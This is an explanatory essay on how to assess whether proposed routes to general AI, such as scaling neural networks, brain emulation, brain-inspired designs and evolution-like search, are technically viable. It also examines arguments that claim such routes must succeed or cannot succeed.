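# Assessing whether a proposed route to general AI is technically viable

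## Routes to general AI and what it means to call one viable

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a hypothetical AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks a human can. People have proposed building one by enlarging the neural networks behind today's chatbots, borrowing methods from the brain, copying a whole brain into software, or using an automated search to reproduce the results of evolution. A route is one such proposal, specific enough that an outsider can list what it needs. It is viable if it would reach general AI with stated resources, regardless of when that happens.

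Judging whether a route to general AI is viable is similar to doing an engineering feasibility study, except that nobody has yet built the product and, for some routes, nobody knows all the parts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that experts disagree about whether current approaches can reach general AI at all, as well as about when.

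### The target and the basic terms

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", and the AI researcher Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. People still mean different things by it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the cognitive abilities that well-educated individuals commonly have as its standard, and leaves out physical skills and economic value. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues prefer to define it as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

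A route can reach one of these targets and miss another. Sarma and colleagues report that, on the scale Hendrycks and colleagues devised, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with critical gaps in long-term memory. A system with those gaps might still do a great deal of paid work. Anyone who claims that a route will lead to general AI therefore has to say which target they mean.

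Almost every leading AI system today is a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, the network processes an example and makes an error, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. After billions or trillions of examples, the developers can run the model, which means giving it new input and having it compute an output with the trained weights.

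Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, excluding the computation used to run it. Researchers measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does each second, so a machine that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a day does about 9 × 10²² FLOP.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which developers compare systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. In a simple form it reads

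error = floor + a / Cᵇ

where C is training compute and researchers fit the floor, a and b to their experiments. Each tenfold increase in C then removes the same fraction of whatever error remains above the floor. The error in question is usually a narrow one, such as how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. How far a drop in that error carries over into useful abilities is a separate question.

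### The main routes

The largest companies are pursuing general AI by scaling deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers. They plan to keep the basic method while adding computation, data and model size. The first stage of training a leading model already uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers have lately gained as much from further training on particular kinds of task, and from letting the model compute for longer before it answers, as from scaling the first stage. Advocates of this route believe that general AI needs more of these ingredients but no fundamentally new discovery.

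Brain-inspired AI borrows a principle from the brain, such as a learning rule or an architecture, without copying any particular brain. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) calls this the neuromorphic path. One candidate principle comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which the brain's specialised modules compete to place information in a small shared store that all of them can read. Goertzel and others have built such workspaces into AI systems, according to Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*.

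Whole brain emulation would scan the structure of one particular brain in fine detail and run a computer model that reproduces its internal causal workings. The standard account, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), distinguishes emulation from simulation, which matches only outward results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

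Evolution-like search imitates natural selection, the process that produced human intelligence. A programmer would generate many candidate programs or networks, test them, keep the better ones, vary those and repeat. The programmer wouldn't need to know in advance how intelligence works, but would need a lot of computation and tests that reward general ability rather than shortcuts. Such searches already succeed on narrow problems. For example, Genewein and colleagues cite a system that evolved faster algorithms for multiplying matrices.

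Advocates of rival architectures think that current neural network designs lack something that more scale will not supply. The AI researcher Yann LeCun wants systems that build abstract representations of the world, leaving out details such as ripples on a puddle, and that plan by using an internal predictor, called a world model, to compare the outcomes of hypothetical actions. Another proposal is program synthesis, in which the system searches for a short program that reproduces a few examples, then applies it to new cases. *Toward General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 review, lists a broader range of approaches: symbolic ones (explicit rules and logic), emergentist ones (abilities that arise from many simple units), hybrids of the two, and universalist ones, which begin from a mathematical definition of an ideal agent.

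The boundaries between routes are loose. The scaling route already includes an idea partly inspired by human thinking, because the "attention" mechanism in today's language models, which lets a network weigh some words more heavily than others, grew partly out of Yoshua Bengio's interest in how people concentrate. Eth places the emulation of a generic human brain, rather than a specific person's, somewhere between emulation and the brain-inspired path. An assessor should therefore ask which version of a route is being proposed, because they can judge little from its name.

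As of December 2026, scaled neural networks are far ahead of the other routes to general AI. Genewein and colleagues list achievements of current systems that include proving finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and converting a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. They judge these models superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as general AI.

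### Four claims inside "it could work"

When somebody says that a route could work, the sentence may carry any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Physics and logic allow it.
2. It would succeed with unlimited resources.
3. It would succeed with resources that somebody could afford.
4. A named programme could achieve it, starting from present knowledge.

Different evidence bears on each claim. The claim about physics and logic usually rests on an argument from principle. For emulation, that argument relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can compute any function that a physical process computes. If the brain's activity is such a process, a computer can in principle reproduce it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this as the basis for emulation but add that it does not show the computation is feasible.

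Mathematicians who study ideal agents assume unlimited computing resources. The best known of these agents is AIXI, a formal agent that learns from its surroundings and chooses actions to maximise expected reward across every environment that a computer could simulate. Theorists have proved strong optimality results for AIXI, but it is incomputable, so real machines can only approximate it, as Genewein and colleagues note. The results describe an upper limit of intelligence but do not give researchers a design they can build.

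A claim that a route is affordable needs a budget. "Feasible with enough computing power" has no definite meaning until its author states how much computing power and data the route would need and roughly what it would cost. A claim about a named programme also needs to specify who would do the work, which instruments and existing theory they would use, and what they would do first.

A simulation of a human brain molecule by molecule shows how far apart these claims can lie. Nothing in known physics forbids it, and on an unlimited computer it should behave as a brain does. Now put rough numbers on it. A brain of 1.4 kilograms, mostly water, contains about 10²⁶ atoms. Simulations of molecular motion advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. If each atom cost a single operation per step, which is far too generous, one second of brain activity would take

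10²⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need 10²³ seconds, more than 200,000 times the age of the universe. The proposal satisfies the first two claims but fails the third. It also fails the fourth, even with a vastly better computer, because nobody knows how to record where all the molecules in a brain are.

Brain emulation may be physically possible at coarser levels of detail even if it is impossible at the finest. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels, from high-level information processing down to quantum interactions. Specialists at their 2007 workshop mostly expected levels 4 to 6 to suffice. These range from networks of spiking neurons to models that also track the cell's electrical state and chemical concentrations. Computing demands grow steeply towards the finer levels. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that the main obstacle at the quantum level may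 be a fundamental limit on what a scanner can measure, which could make it physically impossible to copy a particular brain in that much detail.

Because the claims are nested, each one implies all the weaker ones, and if it fails, the stronger ones fail too. Much confusion comes from reversing these inferences. For example, an enthusiast argues that a brain emulation project deserves funding now because brains are physical, and a sceptic argues that brain emulation is impossible because nobody knows how to do it.

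### Why a date is a separate claim

A forecast of arrival adds assumptions about money, effort and luck to any verdict on viability. The two combine as

P(arrival by year T) = P(viable) × P(arrival by year T, if viable).

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) separates whether brain emulation is feasible from when it might arrive. Sandberg says emulation may not be feasible even in theory, then models its arrival by running many random scenarios for computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience. The model gives a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if emulation is feasible. If a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that emulation is feasible, and a 50 percent chance that it arrives by 2064 if so, their overall forecast for 2064 is 20 percent. Quoting only the 50 percent would take feasibility, the harder question, for granted.

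A viable route may also never produce general AI, because funders lose interest or another route succeeds first. Even a correct forecast date can refer to any of several events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it starts to change society measurably. The last is closer to what forecasters call transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. So a computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

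### Writing the route as a list of requirements

The first step in an assessment is to list everything that must exist, or that somebody must know, for the route to succeed. Each entry should be narrow enough for evidence to bear on it. For emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom began with three capabilities (scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model and running the model). They broke these into twenty smaller ones, including slicing tissue without losing any, identifying synapses in the images and storing the result.

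Each requirement then gets one of four marks:

- Demonstrated: somebody has done it at the scale the route needs.
- Demonstrated only at small scale: it works on a smaller system, and the open question is growth.
- Extrapolated: nobody has done it, but a trend or a theory predicts that it will work.
- Unknown in kind: nobody can yet describe what would meet the requirement.

Every item on the list is necessary, so nineteen marked as demonstrated do not make up for one marked as unknown in kind. Small-scale success is also stronger evidence in some cases than in others. Scaling up may take only money and time if the larger system is many copies of the smaller one, but a small demonstration proves less than it seems to when new problems appear with size.

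A mark below "demonstrated" should come with an experiment that could change it. Sandberg and Bostrom take this rule from Nick Szabo, who called it "falsifiable design". Szabo argued that designers of a technology that exists only on paper should identify the assumptions that no laboratory has tested and propose tests to reduce the uncertainty. He would not treat a proposal as credible for any important decision without this.

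Technology readiness levels are a standard engineering tool for part of this assessment. NASA introduced them in the 1980s with seven levels and extended them to nine in a 1995 paper, according to the US National Academies. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* describes the current scale. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. Level 3 is a proof of concept, level 4 is a component that works in the laboratory, and level 6 is a prototype that deals with all the critical problems of scale. Level 9 is a system that has flown a successful mission. Each level has an exit criterion, a document or test result that an engineer must produce before moving up.

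The scale suits a brain scanner well. The physics of electron microscopes is long established, laboratories have imaged small samples, and an engineer can specify the speed, resolution and error rate needed to scan a whole human brain. The remaining work is to develop a laboratory component into a full-scale machine, and the scale's levels measure progress in that kind of work.

A route that depends on an undiscovered learning algorithm cannot get past level 2, because a team must first document a concept that addresses feasibility and benefit, and there is no concept to document yet. The low level shows that the algorithm is missing, but not how much work remains before someone discovers it. After that, the remaining levels might take very little time, since the computers to test it on already exist. A low level therefore implies a long and roughly predictable development for the scanner,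 but a wait of unknown length for the algorithm.

Readiness levels also fit existing AI systems imperfectly. According to *RAIL* (2026), a paper on classifying the readiness of AI systems, the levels were designed for predictable hardware and software, whereas a trained model depends on its data and may get worse without warning when conditions change after release. Several researchers have adapted the scale. One version runs from 0 to 9 and includes "switchbacks", which let a project drop to an earlier level when a problem surfaces. These adaptations help an assessor to place a system that somebody has already designed, but not an idea that nobody has had yet.

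### Emulation and brain-inspired AI side by side

The two brain-based routes draw on the same science, but according to Eth's comparison, emulation requires more knowledge of details and probably more hardware, while brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding. The table applies the four marks to both. The evidence on emulation comes from the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, and the marks are a judgement about that evidence.

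| Route | Requirement | Best evidence so far | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Image a whole brain finely enough to see synapses | Whole brains of fruit flies and larval zebrafish; about one cubic millimetre of human cortex | Small scale |
| Emulation | Trace the neurons and their connections | Complete for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly; 104 of about 16,000 cells fully checked in the human sample | Small scale |
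| Emulation | Record living neurons, to fit and test the model | About 80 percent of a larval zebrafish brain, half of the worm's neurons, 1 percent of a mouse brain | Small scale |
| Emulation | Infer from structure how each cell behaves | Fly models predict some responses in feeding and grooming circuits; no general method | Extrapolated |
| Emulation | Identify a level of detail that is sufficient | Expert opinion; no decisive test | Extrapolated |
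| Emulation | Run the model | Simulations near human scale, with simplified neurons | Extrapolated for detailed neurons |
| Emulation | Connect the model to a body and surroundings | Worm models with simulated bodies reproduce basic behaviours | Small scale |
| Brain-inspired | Turn a finding about the brain into working software | The attention mechanism in current language models | Demonstrated |
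| Brain-inspired | Computers to train and run the system | Existing data centres | Demonstrated, if the new method costs no more than current ones |
| Brain-inspired | The principle that general intelligence needs and current systems lack | Several candidates, none confirmed | Unknown in kind |

Emulation has the longer list, and no entry is blank, though some of the small-scale marks are weak. No team has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and the recordings that come closest miss individual electrical spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for physical reasons, but they see no comparable barrier to mapping the wiring of dead tissue. They therefore propose learning in small animals how structure determines function, then applying the lesson to large brains that nobody can record in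 full. This strategy depends mostly on inferring behaviour from structure, which has one of the poorer marks in the table. The money and data that emulation requires are a further problem.

"Extrapolated" seems a fairer mark for the entry on level of detail than the worst mark, though that is arguable, since nobody knows whether a faithful model must include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, or individual proteins. Researchers can list these candidates and say how to test each one, by building models of a worm or a fly with and without it and comparing both with the living animal. The answer could add entries to the list. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes that observe what happens inside living synapses across large parts of the brain. Whether the route needs such probes depends on how much of this activity a model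 can safely leave out.

Brain-inspired AI has a shorter list, with three entries. Two appear to be met, but the whole route depends on the third. Even a leading candidate for that entry, global workspace theory, is vague. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who has spent decades on it, told Scientific American that the workspace is "barely a theory" and hoped that engineers would turn it into a working system. This gap also makes the entry on computers uncertain, since nobody can estimate how much computing an algorithm needs before knowing what it is. A short list is therefore poor evidence that a route is close to success. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar point in 2008, when they wrote that emulation had a well-defined goal whereas AI research had no clear measure of its distance from success. Benchmarks now measure performance, but a rising score does not show whether a principle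 is missing, or which one.

Sandberg and Bostrom identify the absence of scale separation as the finding that would most damage the case for emulation. A system has scale separation when its large-scale behaviour does not depend on the particulars of its small-scale behaviour. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following each atom, but they cannot do the same for turbulent fluid, because small eddies keep altering large ones. If the brain has scale separation at some level between the molecule and the whole organ, a model at that level can be faithful. Otherwise the modeller has to simulate everything, which would take something like the 10⁴¹ FLOP per second of the molecular version. Evidence against scale separation could accumulate gradually, for instance if models of a small nervous system kept failing to match the animal however much biological detail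 their builders added. A successful model of the retina or of a fly would be evidence for scale separation, but only in the tissue modelled.

That finding would do little damage to the case for brain-inspired AI, since engineers can borrow a principle from the brain without reproducing one. Evidence against this route is harder to specify, because supporters can turn to another idea when one fails, and a proposal that names no principle cannot be refuted. The most useful test is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. If builders replaced the borrowed mechanism with an ordinary network, using the same data and training compute, and saw no loss in performance, they would have no reason to credit the mechanism for the result. Repeated results of that kind, across many candidate principles and at large scale, would make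 the route less likely to work but would not rule it out. It would be more damaging if neuroscientists found that human generality rests on a very large collection of specialised parts, with no compact principle for an engineer to borrow. For a fair test, supporters should state beforehand which mechanism they mean, which tasks it should help with, and how large a system must be before the benefit appears.

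## Checking arguments that a route must work or cannot work

Some arguments that a route to general AI must succeed or must fail are based on a general fact about brains, evolution, mathematics or computation, without any measurement or prototype. To check one, an assessor writes out every premise, including the unstated ones, and identifies which of the four claims about viability matches the conclusion.

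### The brain as an existence proof

The simplest argument that general AI is possible has three premises:

1. Human brains are generally intelligent.
2. Human brains are physical systems.
3. If one physical system has an ability, people could in principle build another that has it.

If human brains are generally intelligent physical systems, and people can in principle build such systems, then people could in principle build a generally intelligent system. Brains count as generally intelligent because human abilities define the target. Only someone who believes that thinking depends on something non-physical would deny that brains are physical. Most routes need a stronger premise about building, because they plan to use digital computers. They also require that a computer can reproduce whatever the brain does, which the physical Church–Turing thesis implies.

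Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone had built an aircraft, but inventors still had to establish separately that a rigid wing and a propeller would work. Brain emulation stays closest to the natural example, because a sufficiently faithful copy of a human brain should have the same abilities. The case for brain-inspired AI needs the further premise that general intelligence depends on the borrowed principle. The case for scaling needs the premise that a network can reach the same abilities despite differing from the brain in structure and training.

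Even for emulation, the argument shows only that physics and logic allow it. The same premises support simulating a brain molecule by molecule, which is far beyond any computer anyone could afford. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thinking is a form of computation but deny that anyone could feasibly build it. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. The brain is also a finished product, so its existence does not show how hard such a design is to find.

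### The evolutionary argument

Evolution found a design for general intelligence without any understanding of what it was doing, which suggests that the search cannot be hopelessly difficult. The philosopher David Chalmers and Moravec have both argued this way. Shulman and Bostrom separate the argument into steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it was not extremely hard for evolution.
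3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.

They add a premise that engineers would then probably succeed before long, but that premise concerns when engineers would succeed. They also consider a version in which engineers simply rerun evolution on fast computers, but they doubt it because even a century of continued hardware progress would not supply enough computation for a straightforward rerun.

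Engineers could probably search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence. Much of the search went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. An engineer can test for the wanted ability directly and arrange the tests in order of difficulty. However, Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, and someone with enough of that confidence would not need the argument.

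Evolution's success in producing intelligence on Earth does not by itself rule out that the task was extremely hard, because only planets where evolution succeeded contain anyone to consider the question. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. Under Hard Intelligence, evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces them. In either case, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way observers came to exist guarantees what they see.

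How much the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up and learn that your room is among the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn your room number. Learning it cancels that advantage, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

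The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly supports the evolutionary argument. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so the assumption makes it that many times more probable, and no realistic evidence could outweigh that factor. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust the assumption. The assumption also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

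With self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved does not help distinguish the two possibilities, because every evolved observer would report the same thing. Other facts about evolution still can, such as the existence of echolocation, which was not necessary for humans to exist. If one hypothesis implies that echolocation appears on every comparable planet and another that it appears on 1 percent of them, finding it on Earth favours the first by 100 to 1.

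Convergent evolution, in which lineages independently develop the same ability, provides evidence of this kind about intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and they have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. Crows, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, separated from us for about 100 million years, may be comparable in intelligence to the non-human great apes. Human existence did not depend on any of these animals becoming intelligent, so luck in our own ancestry cannot explain why they did.

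These cases make it unlikely that there is a very hard step between a simple nervous system and the mind of a crow. They are weaker evidence about the steps before and after that. All the lineages inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and perhaps also some obscure genetic mechanism that made later brains possible. Eyes, similarly, evolved many times, but always with proteins and regulatory genes inherited from a shared ancestor. An octopus may also use methods that, like those of a chess program, do not extend to human-level thought. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so.

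The timing of evolution bears on the remaining stretch. Call a step hard if it would take, on average, longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n such steps in sequence within time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Earth has used about four-fifths of its habitable period, so among planets that succeed at all, the share that succeed this early is about

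0.8ⁿ.

That probability is 51 percent for three hard steps, 21 percent for seven, and about one in five billion for a hundred. Intelligence therefore probably did not require a long series of hard steps. The model also implies that on planets where intelligence evolves, the hard steps are spread fairly evenly over billions of years, so at most one would fall in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

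One step in the evolution of intelligence could still be arbitrarily improbable. Timing is also some evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve: the physicist Brandon Carter argued that if it typically arose quickly, we should not expect to find ourselves so late in Earth's habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-sampling gives perhaps moderate support to the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. The outlook for engineers is somewhat better, because the improbable steps may be ones that AI does not need to repeat, such as the origin of life. The evolutionary argument most directly supports evolution-like search, and it gives some support to designing a mind by other means. It adds little to the case for emulation, which copies evolution's result and can skip the search.

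### Gödel's theorem and the Lucas–Penrose argument

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments about language models into five kinds, according to the obstacle they claim exists: no computer can do the task; a computer could do it, but not in a practical amount of time; a practical program exists, but a model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data; the model's structure cannot represent the program; or human language is not a computational process. On Guerzhoy's analysis, many arguments that sound like claims about computability or structure are actually claims about learning.

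The most famous argument that no computer could ever match a human mind comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. The philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument against mechanical minds in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in 1989. In outline it runs:

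1. Suppose that a computer program could reproduce everything a human mathematician can prove. Those results would then be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its own statement G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would also have to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to contain everything this person would ever accept as proved, including mistakes. Nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent in this sense, and there is some evidence that it is not. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for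 arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

A defender can answer that mathematicians correct their errors, so the argument should apply only to their considered judgements, not their slips. But nobody has proved those judgements consistent either. And if the argument allows people to make errors and correct them, it should allow machines to do the same. A program that guesses, checks and revises need not assert only the theorems of one consistent system.

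More recent versions of the argument face the same objection, that the limit applies to humans too. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies incompleteness to large language models, including models coupled to programs that verify their output. It concedes that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if modelled as a finite system of the same kind. If humans share the limit, it does not prevent a machine from reaching human level.

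Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows human cognition to be a computational process in some sense, though not one that a Turing machine could carry out. If Penrose were right, every digital route would fail, including brain emulation on a digital computer. The existence proof would still hold, because engineers might build a device that used the same physics as the brain. So far nobody has identified a process in the brain that a computer could not in principle simulate.

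### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a program with human-like behaviour exists but argue that nobody could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The engineer draws samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s, described by a string of up to n binary digits, with a behaviour b that a human might show in it. A smaller set Bₛ within the set B of all possible behaviours counts as human-like in situation s.

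The engineer's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed size K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction is what that probability would be if the program chose behaviours at random. This is a very low standard for human-likeness, because the margin ε(n) can be tiny, provided that it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. The engineer's probability of success only has to meet the same condition.

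A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The Ingenia Theorem states that no tractable method solves AI-by-Learning. The proof works by showing that such a method would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 to be intractable. In that problem somebody supplies labelled strings of binary digits and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to find out which. The proof then goes as follows:

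1. Assume that a tractable method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the labelled strings from any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that it returns on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect one exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
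5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the assumed method cannot exist.

This result, like most results about intractability, depends on widely believed but unproved assumptions related to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind and is at best a "decoy".

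The conclusion does not follow, because the meaning of D changes partway through the proof. This is the central objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). In the description of the task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. When the proof uses strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, D becomes any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A learning method might work well on human behaviour but fail on those strings, in which case there is no contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no tractable method can learn every efficiently samplable distribution. Computer scientists already knew in general terms that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

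Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Moves in human chess games follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to have the regular structure of natural images. Guerzhoy compares ignoring this structure to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because the general class is intractable, even though that puzzle may belong to an easy subclass.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if valid, would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Its mathematics stays the same if "image recognition" replaces "human behaviour", so it would also prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. A neural network learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

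Van Rooij and colleagues could defend their proof by appealing to the flexibility of human thought. They hold that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything that a computer can. If so, human behaviour might include the outputs of functions that no method can learn from examples, such as the hash functions that cryptographers design to be impossible to reverse. Guerzhoy replies that people who carry out long calculations write down the intermediate steps, and data containing those steps may be much easier to learn from. Hiding the steps makes the problem harder but less interesting, since nobody faults a learner for failing to predict messages encrypted with a secret key. A repaired proof would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically, show that an important part of it is unlearnable, and allow for learning methods that happen to suit it. Guerzhoy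 does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

Even a repaired proof would have two further limits. First, intractability describes how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, which does not determine how much is needed at the complexity of human life. Second, the theorem is about imitating people, but a system could meet an ability-based definition of general AI while behaving quite unlike a human. Developers already train models on whether a proof or program is correct, as well as on human examples. Brain emulation falls outside the theorem because its builders would start from the structure of a brain and not only from samples of behaviour.

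### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems look like an even more general obstacle. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists one for learning from labelled examples and another for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Under the first, every learning method does equally well on unseen cases when results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. A sceptic may infer that no method can be general, since any gain on some problems comes with an equal loss on others.

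A row of four lamps illustrates the theorem. Each lamp is on or off, so there are 16 possible patterns. A learner sees the first three lamps and guesses the fourth. Each arrangement of the first three fits two patterns, one with the last lamp on and one with it off, so any rule for guessing is right for 8 of the 16. If lamps in the real world tend to match their neighbours, and only patterns that change at most once along the row occur, then eight patterns remain and some rules are right for more of them than others.

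| Rule for guessing the fourth lamp | Correct over all 16 patterns | Correct over the 8 patterns with at most one change |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the third lamp | 8 | 6 |
| Opposite of the third lamp | 8 | 2 |
| Always off | 8 | 4 |

The rule "same as the third lamp" has a useful inductive bias, which is a preference for some patterns over others before any data arrive. Its success depends on whether that preference matches the world. In most of the problems the theorem averages over, as in the full set of 16 patterns, what the learner has seen has no connection to what comes next. No human can solve those problems either, and no definition of general AI requires solving them.

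Guerzhoy makes the same point about real systems. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small features everywhere in an image, are thought to learn well from photographs because photographs have that kind of structure. Whether a suitable bias exists for general intelligence is an empirical question, so anyone who argues that none exists needs evidence about the world. Because the theorem shows that no learner succeeds without a bias, assessors can reasonably ask the advocates of any route what their system's bias is and why it should suit the tasks that people do.

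### Does the argument also rule out the brain?

Many faulty impossibility arguments would also rule out the human brain, or a machine that already exists. An assessor can check for this by replacing "the machine" with "the brain" throughout the argument. If every premise remains true, the argument would prove that people cannot think, so something in it is wrong. If one premise becomes false, the argument depends on that premise, and the sceptic needs independent evidence that it is true of the machine.

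The no free lunch theorem doesn't show that general AI is impossible. It applies to all learners, including brains, so the same argument would rule out human intelligence. The Lucas–Penrose argument avoids this problem only by assuming that people can see that their own reasoning is consistent, and that assumption lacks support.

One objection to the intractability argument is that children acquire human behaviour in a limited time, partly by observing samples of it. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children inherit a great deal from evolution. But evolution is also a physical process, and it had limited time too. Guerzhoy argues that if producing human-level speakers really is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth and we are here to notice it. The second option is Hard Intelligence again. A sceptic can hold that view without contradiction,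 but it assumes a lot, and the proof gives no reason to accept it. It is easier to deny that the task was intractable.

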